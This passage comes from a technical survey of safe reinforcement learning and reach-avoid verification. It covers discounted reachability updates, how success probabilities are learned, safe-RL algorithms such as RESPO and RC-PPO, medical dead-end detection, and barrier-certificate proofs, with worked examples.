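El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, study the same kind of discounting for problems that involve only reaching a target or only avoiding a set. Their update covers an interval of length σ. For a reach problem, it takes whichever is better, the best discounted margin during the interval or e^(−λσ) times the value at the end of it. They prove that repeating this update converges to a unique value function, which is also the solution of the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

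El-Hajj and colleagues' update is Li and colleagues' update without the constraints and the disturbance. I think El-Hajj and colleagues' more useful addition is their analysis of what happens when small time steps replace continuous motion. They show that the error in the final values is at most the error of a single update divided by 1 − e^(−λσ), where σ is the time step. With λ = 1, this bound is about 10 times the single-update error for σ = 0.1 and about 100 times for σ = 0.01. A shorter step also slows convergence. An error takes about 7 updates to halve with σ = 0.1 and about 69 with σ = 0.01. But a shorter step often makes the numerical approximation more accurate, so the designer has to compromise.

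El-Hajj and colleagues train a neural network on values calculated at randomly chosen states. They calculate these values by simulating a known model, and they acknowledge that "approximate dynamic programming" describes the method more precisely than reinforcement learning. They report close agreement with conventional Hamilton-Jacobi solutions, including the boundaries of the reachable sets. To do without the model, a program would have to replace the simulations with recorded moves.

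### Tasks with two objectives

A robot often has to do more than reach one target safely. A drone may have to land and then stay safe, or a delivery robot may have to visit two places. Hirsch and colleagues describe research that breaks such tasks into basic ones, such as reaching and avoiding, and solves these in turn.

Suppose a robot must reach two targets, A and B, with margins ℓ_A and ℓ_B. We first find V_A and V_B, the values for reaching each target alone. If the robot reaches A first, only B is left, so its score at that moment is max{ℓ_A, V_B}. If it reaches B first, its score is max{ℓ_B, V_A}. The lower of these scores can serve as the target margin of a single reach problem. In the drift example, a robot that has to collect a parcel from cell 2 and deliver it to cell 6 can succeed from cell 1. From cell 3 it can still reach cell 6, but it can't go back for the parcel.

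Safe landing works similarly. We first calculate V_safe, the value for staying safe forever, and then use max{ℓ, V_safe} as the target margin so that the drone looks for a landing place where it can remain safe. Li and colleagues go further and require the agent to settle in a region inside the target. They first calculate a function that identifies such a region and how to stay there, then solve a reach-avoid problem with that region as the target.

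A learner can apply a discounted update to each stage, but errors carry over from one stage to the next. With Hsu and colleagues' update, the first stage misses some feasible states, so the second stage has a smaller target and misses more feasible states. Wrongly classifying a state as feasible in the first stage is worse, because the second stage may send the robot straight to that state.

### What does the learned number mean under noise?

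The proofs above assume that the next state is predictable, or that an opponent controls the disturbance. If the next state is random, Q-learning averages over the outcomes it has seen, so it learns an average margin, not the probability of success. The following table compares the two for four actions, each with two possible final margins. As before, a margin of zero or less means success.

| Possible margins, with their probabilities | Average margin | Probability of success |
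|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (0.5) or +0.5 (0.5) | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 (0.5) or +0.1 (0.5) | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 (0.99) or +20 (0.01) | +0.101 | 0.99 |
| −0.5 (0.2) or +0.1 (0.8) | −0.02 | 0.2 |

The first two actions are equally likely to succeed, but only the second counts as feasible. The results are worse for the last two. One succeeds 99% of the time but counts as infeasible because its rare failures end far from the target, while the other usually fails but counts as feasible because its failures end close to the target.

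An average margin can still be useful to someone who cares how badly a robot misses, though it depends on the scale of the margins. If the designer multiplied all positive margins by ten, the second action's average would rise from −0.2 to +0.25, but its probability of success would stay the same.

We can recover a probability by setting every margin to −1 where the agent meets the condition and +1 where it doesn't. Hsu and colleagues' update then gives V = 1 − 2κ_γ, where κ_γ is the discounted probability of success. In the two-route example with γ = 0.9, κ_γ is 0.704 for the long route, so V is about −0.41. A policy passes the test V ≤ 0 when its discounted probability of success is at least one half. A designer who needs 95% reliability would have to use a different threshold and allow for the discounting.

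This choice discards the distance information that made margins attractive. A robot that always misses the target gets the same score whether it misses by a centimetre or a kilometre.

### Learning the probability itself

Hoshino and Nakahira learn the probability directly for problems with a deadline. They include the remaining time in the state and freeze the agent as soon as it enters the target or the unsafe set. When time runs out, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is in the target and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward equals the probability of reaching the target safely before the deadline, so standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate it.

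This method doesn't need discounting. The remaining time falls on every step, so the agent can never return to the same state, and a wrong value can't persist by being updated from itself, as it can in the pit or in cell 7. In the two-route example with three moves, the correct learned value at the start is 0.87, which matches the backward calculation.

Values learned from recorded moves can still be inaccurate, especially in states the agent rarely visits. Hoshino and Nakahira therefore also use the differential equation that the probability satisfies in continuous time. At randomly chosen states, they calculate how far the neural network's values are from satisfying the equation, and train the network to reduce this error. A network trained this way is called *physics-informed*.

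This second kind of training can fail on its own. In the earlier example of Brownian motion between an unsafe point at 0 and a target at 1, the equation is ½V″ = 0 and the correct answer is V(x) = x. A network that outputs zero everywhere also satisfies the equation, but it is wrong at every point above 0 and violates only the condition that V must be one at the target. Hoshino and Nakahira point out that training can get stuck near such trivial answers because information about success has to spread inwards from the boundaries.

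Their solution is to start mainly with recorded moves, which give the network a rough version of the right answer, and then gradually give more weight to the equation and the boundary values. Between training runs, a language model adjusts when this shift happens. In a drone or car version of the two-route problem, the robot would first learn from experience which route tends to work, then use the equation to refine its estimates.

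If the errors in the equation and at the boundaries are small, the network's value is provably close to the learned policy's success probability, even if that policy isn't the best one. The error bound contains a constant that depends on the system. The proof assumes that random noise affects the state in every direction. Many vehicle models violate this assumption, because noise affects a vehicle's speed directly but its position only through the speed. The proof also uses a slightly smoothed version of the target to avoid a jump in the value at its edge.

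Hoshino and Nakahira compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and a purely physics-informed method on a one-dimensional problem with a known solution. Their combined method avoided the trivial answers and recovered the probability accurately. They also applied it to a problem with eight state variables, including time, in which a car has to hold a controlled skid. No exact solution was available, but the learned probabilities were consistent with the outcomes of simulated runs.

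The reward construction needs no model, but the physics-informed part does, because its equation contains the drift and the strength of the noise. If neither is known, a robot can use only the reward construction, without the accuracy bound.

A simpler way to estimate a fixed policy's probability of success from a single starting state is to run the policy many times and count the successes. This needs no model, margins or neural network. With 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is at most about 0.016. Hoshino and Nakahira note that such sampling methods work in high dimensions but don't give the probability for every state. They are still a good way to check a network's value at the states that matter most.

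## How do safe reinforcement learning methods use feasibility?

In much of safe reinforcement learning, a state is *feasible* if some policy starting from it can satisfy the constraints forever. This definition doesn't involve reaching a goal. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both use the word this way. For example, if a fast car is too close to an obstacle to brake in time, its state is infeasible, though still safe because the car hasn't hit anything yet.

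To relate this meaning to κ, let φ_π(x) be the probability that a policy π ever violates a constraint, starting from x. The probability of staying safe forever is then 1 − φ_π. If a run stops when the agent reaches the goal, every successful run is also a safe one, so 1 − φ_π is at least as large as κ_π. The difference is the probability that the run ends in a dead end or never ends. In the two-route example:

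| Robot | κ_π | 1 − φ_π |
|---|---|---|
| takes the short route | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| takes the long route | 0.889 | 1 |
| waits at the start forever | 0 | 1 |
| is already in the pit | 0 | 1 |

The difference can also be reversed if the run continues after success, as in the version of the drift example where the robot can reach the target safely but can't stay safe afterwards.

The two meanings agree if each run stops at success and every run ends in either success or a violation. A designer can arrange this by setting a deadline and counting a miss as a violation. The robot in the pit is then certain to violate a constraint, so its state is infeasible in both senses.

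### Limits on average cost

Safe reinforcement learning usually uses a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each violation has a cost and the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. But a limit on the average allows rare, severe violations. If the limit is 1 per trip, a car may scrape the kerb at a cost of 1 on every trip, or have a crash with a cost of 100 on one trip in a hundred.

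Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a crash with a cost of 100 after 500 steps adds only about 0.66 to the discounted total, so a policy that was certain to cause it would still meet the limit. Yu and colleagues object that a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because a collision can happen in a single moment.

A limit of zero would rule out all violations, since costs are never negative. But if outcomes are random, there may be no policy that meets this limit. A limit of zero can also make learning difficult. When Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) tried it with a standard algorithm in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm caused few violations but earned almost no reward.

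### Reward inside the feasible set, safety outside it

Yu and colleagues replace the average with the worst moment of the run. If g is the safety margin, which is positive when the agent violates a constraint, the safety value of a policy satisfies

V_safe(x) = max{g(x), V_safe(x′)}.

The method assumes deterministic dynamics, under which the policy stays safe from a state x exactly when V_safe(x) ≤ 0. From feasible states, it maximises reward while keeping V_safe at zero or below. From infeasible states, where a violation is unavoidable, it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation. This is less restrictive than always choosing the safest action, which is only necessary at the edge of the feasible set.

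The algorithm doesn't know the feasible set in advance. It gives each state a *Lagrange multiplier* λ(x), which acts as a price on violations, and repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and records the reward, the safety margin and the next state.
2. One neural network updates its estimate of future reward, and another updates V_safe.
3. The policy changes to increase the reward minus λ(x) V_safe(x).
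4. The price λ(x) rises where V_safe is positive and falls where it is negative.

In a feasible state, the penalty weight settles at a level that keeps the agent safe, but in an infeasible state, V_safe stays positive and the weight keeps rising to a large upper limit. If the weight is 1,000 and V_safe is 0.5, the penalty is 500, so a reward of 10 hardly affects the choice of action. Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. Among other assumptions, the proof requires finitely many states, and the estimates must change fastest and the weights slowest.

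For V_safe, they use the discounted safety update from 2019, so the learned set can include some infeasible states.

In the first test, the agent controls a point moving along a line by setting its acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. The point's position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. At position 2 and velocity 2, the point needs another 4 units to stop, so it will overshoot the limit. From position 1 at the same velocity, it can just stop in time. The learned feasible set closely matched a numerical solution.

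In a second test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside that range. After training, the method followed the circle accurately within the range, without violations. A more conservative method also avoided violations, but its drone only flew horizontally. Methods that used average costs or penalties earned more reward by leaving the range. Early in training, however, the method caused more violations because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

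### When violations depend on chance

If outcomes are random, almost every state may carry some risk, and a feasible set that requires perfect safety could be nearly empty. Ganai and colleagues therefore use the probability of a violation, φ_π. It is one in a state that violates a constraint, and elsewhere it is the average over the next states:

φ_π(x) = E[φ_π(x′)].

Ganai and colleagues also change what the agent does outside the feasible set. Suppose two plans for a car that has left the road both have a worst violation of 5. One returns to the road after two steps, while the other continues along the verge with a violation of 4 at every later step. V_safe is 5 for both plans, so minimising it does not favour the plan that returns. Ganai and colleagues instead minimise C, the expected discounted sum of all violations, which is lower for that plan.

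In a deterministic problem, this provably makes the agent re-enter the feasible set whenever it can, provided γ is close enough to one. Suppose a car has left the road and receives an immediate penalty of 5 for returning or a penalty of 1 per step for staying off. The total discounted penalty for staying off is 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 when γ = 0.9, so the car returns, but only 3.3 when γ = 0.7, so it stays off.

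The algorithm, RESPO, learns an estimate p of the violation probability under the safest policy. Where R is the expected reward, it trains the policy to minimise

(1 − p)(−R + λC) + pC.

When p is zero, the agent maximises reward with a penalty for violations. When p is one, it only minimises violations, and for values in between it combines the two objectives. After each batch of experience, the program updates the estimates of R and C, then the policy, then p, and then λ, each with a smaller learning rate than the one before.

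Here, p is the probability of a violation under the "safest" policy, the one with the lowest expected cost, which may not have the lowest probability of a violation. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 chance of a violation that costs 10, and another is certain to cause one that costs 0.5. The second plan has the lower expected cost, so the correct p is one, even though the first plan would give the agent a 0.9 chance of avoiding any violation. The training update also discounts p, so with γ = 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps away gives a p of about 0.37.

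Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on simulated robots with up to 76 sensor readings, and it usually earned the most reward of the safety methods. In a task where a robot must press buttons among moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but caused over three times as many violations. RESPO had no violations in a running task, but only kept them low in some others. When the researchers kept p but returned to minimising the worst violation, total violations rose sharply, which suggests much of the improvement comes from minimising the sum of all violations.

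In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the walls and stay more than 0.5 metres apart, and they were supposed to stay within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. RESPO always avoided the walls and usually kept the required distance. It let the drones drift too far apart while one waited for the other, which is reasonable because they couldn't both be in the tunnel. The other methods hit the walls.

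### Emergency collision avoidance

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, learned a safety value from recorded driving, because a car can't learn the limits of safe driving by crashing repeatedly. Five professional drivers made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around an obstacle. With some artificial variation added, this gave about 4.4 million steps, and about 35% of the trajectories included a collision.

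The safety margin covers both collisions and loss of control, since a car that swerves around an obstacle may then skid. The records contain only manoeuvres that the drivers tried, and a network's estimates for other manoeuvres may be too optimistic. The program therefore fits a value weighted towards the safest recorded actions, instead of searching over every possible action.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a driving policy in simulation with a limit on expected cost. The cost is zero while the learned safety value is zero or less, and it rises to at most 1 per step as the value increases. The car therefore incurs this cost when it enters a state from which a crash looks unavoidable, before the crash happens. But the limit still applies to an average, and it was set at 1, so a run could include a step at the maximum cost and still meet it.

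One experiment compared the full method with two variants on a slippery road, using ten random seeds for each. The car had to pass an obstacle 40 metres ahead and return to its lane by 80 metres, without leaving the road or turning too far.

| Method | No collision | Reached the target properly |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% |
| Cost based only on the present margin | 100% | 70% |
| Simpler update for the price on violations | 100% | 90% |

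All three methods look equally good when only collisions are counted, but they differ when the car must also complete the manoeuvre. With ten seeds, the 90% result differs from the full method's by only one failure.

In a test on a real car at about 15 m/s, the learned policy and a conventional planner both avoided the obstacle. The policy's peak rate of turning was 15.5 degrees per second, about half the planner's 32.1, and its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the planner. This suggests that the policy can work outside the simulator, but one comparison can't show how often it would fail.

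### The cheapest safe way to the target

The methods above include the goal only in the reward, so they don't require the agent to reach it. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) makes reaching the target safely a constraint and minimises the total cost, such as energy use, among the policies that satisfy it. The paper assumes deterministic dynamics, so success is either certain or impossible. Its method is therefore a special case of the earlier rule, which maximises the probability of success first and minimises cost second.

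Designers more often combine the two aims by subtracting a weighted cost from a reward for reaching the goal. So and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which an agent is equally likely to start at A or B:

| Start | Action | Reaches a goal? | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | yes | 10 | 10 |
| A | right | yes | 20 | 20 |
| B | left | yes | 30 | 20 |
| B | right | no | 0 | 0 |

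The agent should go left from both A and B. If w is the weight on cost, left is better than right at A when 10 − 10w > 20 − 20w, which requires w > 1. At B, left is better when 20 − 30w > 0, which requires w < 2/3, so no weight makes left better at both.

A limit on average cost doesn't help. The correct plan costs 20 on average and earns a reward of 15. With a limit of 20, the agent can earn 16.67 by going right from A and giving up in a third of its runs from B. (The paper prints 23.33, but the conclusion is the same.)

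But the example depends on the unequal rewards. If every goal had a reward of 20, any positive weight below 2/3 would give the correct plan. In a finite deterministic problem without discounting, equal rewards and a small enough weight always work. The designer still has to know how small the weight must be, and a very small weight makes differences in cost hard for a learner to detect.

So and colleagues avoid the weight by giving the agent a budget. They add two variables to the state, which record whether the agent has ever been unsafe and how much of its budget is left. The agent succeeds if it reaches the target without ever being unsafe or exceeding its budget. The smallest budget with which it can succeed is the lowest possible cost.

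Suppose a short hop costs 1 and a long hop costs 3 in the drift example. The fastest safe run from cell 1 makes two long hops and one short hop, for a total cost of 7. A slower run through cells 2, 3 and 5 takes four hops but costs only 6. The task is feasible with a budget of 6 but not with a budget of 5.

Their algorithm, RC-PPO, works in two phases:

1. It trains a policy and a reach value on runs with randomly chosen budgets, so that both depend on the budget.
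2. It fixes the policy's most likely action in each state, retrains the value for that policy, and searches for the smallest budget at which the value is zero or less. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible budgets.

In simulated tasks, RC-PPO reached the target about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. When swinging a pendulum upright, it learned to build up energy slowly, which took longer but used less effort. Its cost was 35.3, compared with 92.0 for RESPO and 97.7 for the best weighted sum. All three methods always reached the target, even with random noise added to the controls. RC-PPO's advantage was smaller with the most noise, when the costs were 132.9 for RC-PPO, 179.2 for RESPO and 150.2 for the weighted sum.

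The researchers also tried many weighted sums, with goal rewards from 2 to 20,000, and none matched RC-PPO's combination of success rate and cost. But all of these sums penalised every step outside the goal, which discourages slow, low-cost solutions. The search is therefore good evidence against the usual reward design, but weaker evidence against weighted sums in general.

So and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on deterministic dynamics. They also note that two policies that miss the target can have the same value even if only one is unsafe, so the method doesn't always select the safer one.

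### Dead ends in medical records

For a patient in intensive care, a dead end is a state from which no treatment can prevent death. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian et al., 2021) searches hospital records for such states. Doctors can't try treatments at random to find the best one, but records of past deaths may be enough to show which treatments to avoid.

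They learn two undiscounted values for each state and treatment:

- Q_D has a reward of −1 for death and zero otherwise, so −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment.
- Q_R has a reward of +1 for recovery and zero otherwise, so it is the highest achievable probability of recovery.

In a dead end, Q_D is −1 and Q_R is zero for every treatment. If every patient eventually recovers or dies, the correct values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and the two meanings of feasibility are equivalent. Learning both still provides a check, because separately trained networks may make different errors.

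The *security condition* limits how often a policy may choose risky treatments. If a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, it should choose a treatment with an 80% risk at most 20% of the time. A policy meets the condition if it chooses each treatment with probability at most 1 + Q_D, because −Q_D is at least as large as the risk of a dead end or immediate death.

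This is a weak rule for choosing treatments. If one drug always works and another leads to a dead end half the time, the rule still lets doctors give up to half of their patients the second drug. If there are only three treatments and each has an 80% risk of a dead end, the rule limits each to 20% of patients, so no policy can satisfy it. The values are more useful as warnings, which is how Fatemi and colleagues use them.

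The data covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records included 44 measurements in four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One network summarised each patient's history, and two others estimated Q_D and Q_R. The program raised a red flag for a patient when the median values across the treatments fell below −0.25 for Q_D and 0.75 for Q_R. At a true dead end, Q_D is −1 and Q_R is zero. The thresholds are far from these values, so a red flag means the estimated risk is high, but it doesn't prove that the patient can't be saved.

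The researchers tested the program on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. It flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors, or about 92 and 13 patients if these percentages refer to the whole test group. A long-lasting flag was therefore a strong warning, but most of the patients who died never had one.

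They also examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, where yellow is an earlier warning with looser thresholds. Patients who later died and those who survived had similar estimated values and organ failure scores before the flag, but these diverged afterward. The estimates began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the networks rated some other treatments as safer than the ones the doctors chose.

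Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the choice of treatment may have contributed to some deaths. The records can't establish this, because doctors give stronger treatments to patients who seem sicker, sometimes for reasons that the measurements don't capture. The records also can't show that an untried treatment would have failed. Some of the recorded "deaths" mark when doctors disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment, so a state can look like a dead end partly because people had already judged it to be one. Fatemi and colleagues hadn't tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review its warnings, and they say that nobody should use it on its own to withhold treatment.

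## How can a lower bound on the probability be proved?

A *certificate* is a function of the state whose properties prove that a policy succeeds with at least a certain probability. It provides the guarantee that a neural network's estimate of κ lacks, without the finite list of states that the methods for computing reliable bounds need. Anyone can check the properties one state at a time, looking only one step ahead, without having to trust the program that found the function.

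### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate called a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, like a gambler's money in a casino. Let B(x) be the certificate, and let p be the success probability we want to prove. We first set a danger level M = 1/(1 − p), which is 10 if p is 0.9. The conditions are:

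- B is never negative.
- B is at most 1 at every starting state.
- B is at least M at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where B is at most M, the expected value of B after the next step is lower than B by at least some fixed ε > 0.

If the states are continuous, B must also be continuous.

Suppose we follow B along a run and stop as soon as the agent reaches the target or B reaches M. Until then, B falls by at least ε per step on average. Since B starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, the average number of steps before we stop is at most 1/ε, so we stop with probability 1. The paper's proof leaves out the division by ε, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

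Let q be the probability that B reaches M before the agent reaches the target. Since B is never negative, its average final value is at least qM. This average can't exceed the starting value, so qM ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1 − p. In all other runs, the agent reaches the target, and it can't have visited an unsafe state on the way because B would have reached M there. So the agent succeeds with probability at least p. In the same way, a gambler who starts an unfavourable game with one coin and can't borrow has at most a one in ten chance of reaching ten coins.

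If there are unsafe states, the method can prove a bound of 0.999 but not 1, because M is infinite when p = 1. If there are none, it can also prove a bound of 1, provided the expected value falls at every state outside the target.

### A certificate for the long route

To prove that a robot on the long route in the two-route example succeeds with probability at least 0.85, we use a danger level of 1/0.15, or about 6.67.

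| State | B | Expected B after the next move | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | 1 | 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.865 | 0.135 |
| s1 (corridor) | 0.85 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 6.7 = 0.755 | 0.095 |
| g (goal) | 0 | not needed in the target | – |
| c (cliff) | 6.7 | not needed above M | – |
| d (pit) | 6.7 | not needed above M | – |

All four conditions hold with ε = 0.095, which completes the proof.

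For other values of p, we can set the pit's value just above M. The corridor's value must then exceed M/9, and the start's value must be above the corridor's but at most 1. This is possible exactly when M < 9, or p < 8/9. For the short route, the same calculation requires M < 4, or p < 0.75. The certified bounds can therefore be as close as we like to the true probabilities.

The pit is not an unsafe state, so the third condition doesn't apply to it. But the robot stays there forever, so B can't fall, and the only way to satisfy the fourth condition is to give B a value above M there. The designer therefore doesn't need to list the dead ends.

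The robot that always waits at s0 has no certificate, because waiting never lowers B. If we only required that B not rise on average (ε = 0), we could set B to zero at s0 and wrongly certify any success probability for this robot. The conditions would then prove only that the agent is likely to stay safe.

### Training a policy and its certificate together

Žikelić and colleagues use one neural network for the policy and another for the certificate. They first train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving it a reward in the target and a penalty in the unsafe set. Two programs then take turns:

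1. The *learner* adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states. It estimates the expected next value of B by averaging over random samples of the noise.
2. The *verifier* checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the proof is complete. If they fail somewhere, it adds the states where they fail to the learner's samples and makes its grid finer for the next round.

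The verifier doesn't use the learner's estimates, so errors in them can't make the proof wrong. It divides the possible noise into small cells, finds an upper bound on B in each, and combines these into an upper bound on B's expected value. The last layer of the certificate network outputs only positive numbers, so the first condition always holds.

The verifier can't visit infinitely many states, so it checks the fourth condition at grid points and requires a larger fall there. How much larger depends on the networks' and the dynamics' *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast each function can change. If these constants are L_B for the certificate, L_π for the policy and L_f for the dynamics, and every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the expected fall at each grid point must be more than τK, where

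K = L_B (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

B differs by at most τL_B between a state and its nearest grid point, and the expected next value of B differs by at most τL_B L_f (L_π + 1). These bounds add up to τK, so B still decreases in expectation at every state between grid points.

For example, if L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and L_B = 3, then K = 12. With τ = 0.001, B must fall by more than 0.012 at every grid point. A square with sides of length 3 needs about 9 million points at this spacing, and a cube needs at least 27 billion. To allow a coarser grid, the learner also penalises large Lipschitz constants. Unlike the gridding methods described earlier, this check has no error that grows with the number of steps, so it works without a deadline.

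Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, each with two state variables, and allowed three hours for each attempt. They compared it with an extension of an earlier method, which first finds a function that proves the agent will reach the target and then checks its values on the unsafe set.

| System | Best bound, new method | Best bound, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited controls | 93.3% | 83.4% |
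| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering between two obstacles | 90.4% | none found |

The linear system task is easy. The agent starts within 0.05 of the target and more than 1 away from the unsafe set, and the noise moves each variable by at most 0.01 per step. By the paper's equations, a control of 0.2 in the right direction puts the agent in the target after one step, whatever the noise, so κ* is one. The 93.3% bound therefore reflects how hard it is to find a good policy and a proof for it, more than how hard the task is.

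In a second experiment, they gave the policies only 20 rounds of initial training instead of 100. They found no certificate for any of the three systems when they kept these policies fixed. Letting the policy change along with the certificate allowed them to prove bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but they still failed on the pendulum. So the method can repair some weak policies but needs a reasonable one to start from. A failed search doesn't show that a policy is bad, since the program may have missed a certificate that exists.

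### Other certificates without a deadline

The reach-avoid supermartingale belongs to a larger family of *barrier certificates*. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compared several of these. All of them have to rule out runs that go on forever without reaching the target, and they do it in different ways:

| Certificate | How it rules out endless runs | Main limitation |
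|---|---|---|
| One function for safety, another for progress | The progress function falls by a fixed amount at every safe state outside the target | The agent must have a positive chance of staying safe forever |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | B falls by a fixed amount, or by a fixed fraction in another version | The system must have a known region that it can never leave |
| Discounted function | Each step multiplies the expected next value by λ < 1 | The designer has to choose λ |
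| Function with an auxiliary function | A bounded second function must rise on average wherever the first is positive | The program has to find two functions |

The requirement to stay safe forever excludes many ordinary tasks. Suppose a drone hovers in a bounded area where random gusts can be arbitrarily strong. A gust will eventually blow it out of the area, so no pair of safety and progress functions can prove anything about it, even if it almost always completes its delivery first. The pair also fails in the two-route example unless we count the pit as unsafe, because the progress function can't decrease there.

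Strong gusts are also a problem for the reach-avoid supermartingale, because they can carry the drone out of any bounded region on which B is defined. Cao and colleagues note that also requiring B to be at least M outside the region fixes this. Another solution, used by Xue (2024) in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, is to freeze the system when it leaves the safe set, so that the certificate only has to cover the safe set and the states the system can reach from it in one step.

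The discounted function h avoids both limitations. It is at most 1 in the target and at most 0 outside the safe set, and at every other state

h(x) ≤ λ E[h(x′)].

If h is bounded on the safe set, its starting value is a lower bound on the probability of success. The discount shrinks the contribution of undecided runs to zero over time, so only successful runs can contribute a positive amount, and each contributes at most 1. In the two-route example, the discounted success probability from earlier can serve as h. With λ = 0.99, it gives a lower bound of 0.869 on the probability that the long route succeeds.

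Cao and colleagues also show that we can turn any reach-avoid supermartingale into a discounted certificate with the formula h = 1 − (1 − p)B, if we require the inequality only where h is at least zero. For our certificate, h is 0.85 at the start, 0.8725 in the corridor, 1 at the goal and −0.005 in the pit. Discounted certificates of this kind can therefore prove everything that reach-avoid supermartingales can, and possibly more.

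### Polynomials or neural networks?

If the dynamics are polynomial, a program can look for a polynomial certificate instead of a neural network. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. Finding such sums is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. This method doesn't need a grid, but the optimisation problem grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial.

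The search is simplest when the conditions are linear in the unknown functions. The auxiliary-function certificate has linear conditions, as does the discounted certificate once the designer fixes λ. The conditions for the reach-avoid supermartingale are nonlinear because the set of states where B must fall depends on B.

Cao and colleagues tried the certificates on four systems with two variables. The discounted and auxiliary-function certificates worked on all four when either polynomials or neural networks were allowed. In two of the three polynomial systems, semidefinite programming succeeded and the neural search failed. The fourth system contains a sine function, so only the neural search could handle it.

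Network size also mattered. For one system and a bound of 0.8, training small networks produced discounted and auxiliary-function certificates but no reach-avoid supermartingale. Training slightly larger networks produced all three. Training ran for at most ten rounds, so some of the failures may be due to the search rather than the type of certificate.

### Certificates with a deadline

When there is a deadline, a safety certificate can rise slightly on average, because the total rise is limited and can be included in the bound. Without a deadline, no average rise is allowed, since even a tiny rise per step would eventually add up to a large one. In the simplest case of a result by Xue, the certificate is a function that is at least 1 outside the safe set, is never negative inside it, and rises by at most β per step on average. The probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is then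 at most the function's starting value plus βN. If the function starts at 0.02 and β is 0.001, the agent leaves within 50 steps with probability at most 0.07.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) explains such results through dynamic programming. Working backwards from the deadline gives the exact success probabilities, and a certificate gives a simpler function that bounds them from one side at every step. The paper also shows that older safety certificates with a deadline work this way, and that their conditions were stricter than necessary at unsafe states.

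For reach-avoid problems, the function must not exceed the exact probabilities. In the simplest version of their certificate, the claimed bound with k steps left is v(x) + kβ. This bound must be at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in the unsafe set for every k up to the deadline. Because the bound is linear in k, it is enough to check these limits at k = 0 and at the largest k. At the remaining states, the bound must be at most 0 when k = 0, and v must rise by at least β per step on average. If the bound is correct with k − 1 steps left, one step of the recursion shows that it is correct with k.

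The bound can be loose because the same function has to work for every number of steps left. On the long route with three moves, counting the pit as unsafe, the best lower bound the simplest version can prove is 0.41. The full version adds a scaling factor, and the best choice of that factor raises the bound to about 0.62, compared with a true probability of 0.864. The exact calculation is easier for a problem this small, so certificates with a deadline are mainly useful when there are too many states for dynamic programming.

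### When must a certificate exist?

If a search for a certificate fails, the policy may be too unreliable to meet the bound, or it may meet the bound but the conditions are too strict for any certificate to exist. A *converse theorem* rules out the second explanation by showing that a certificate exists whenever the bound holds.

Such a theorem was already known for the discounted certificate and a single starting state. If the success probability is strictly above the threshold, the discounted success probability is a certificate for some λ close enough to one. On the long route, a threshold of 0.85 requires a λ of about 0.981, and a threshold of 0.88 requires about 0.996. No λ below one works when the threshold equals the success probability, 8/9.

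A set of starting states is harder, because each state may need a different λ, and these values might get arbitrarily close to one. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, prove that a single λ works for the whole set under four assumptions:

- The next state depends continuously on the present state.
- The safe set and the target don't include their boundaries.
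- The set of starting states is closed and bounded.
- The success probability is strictly above the threshold at every starting state.

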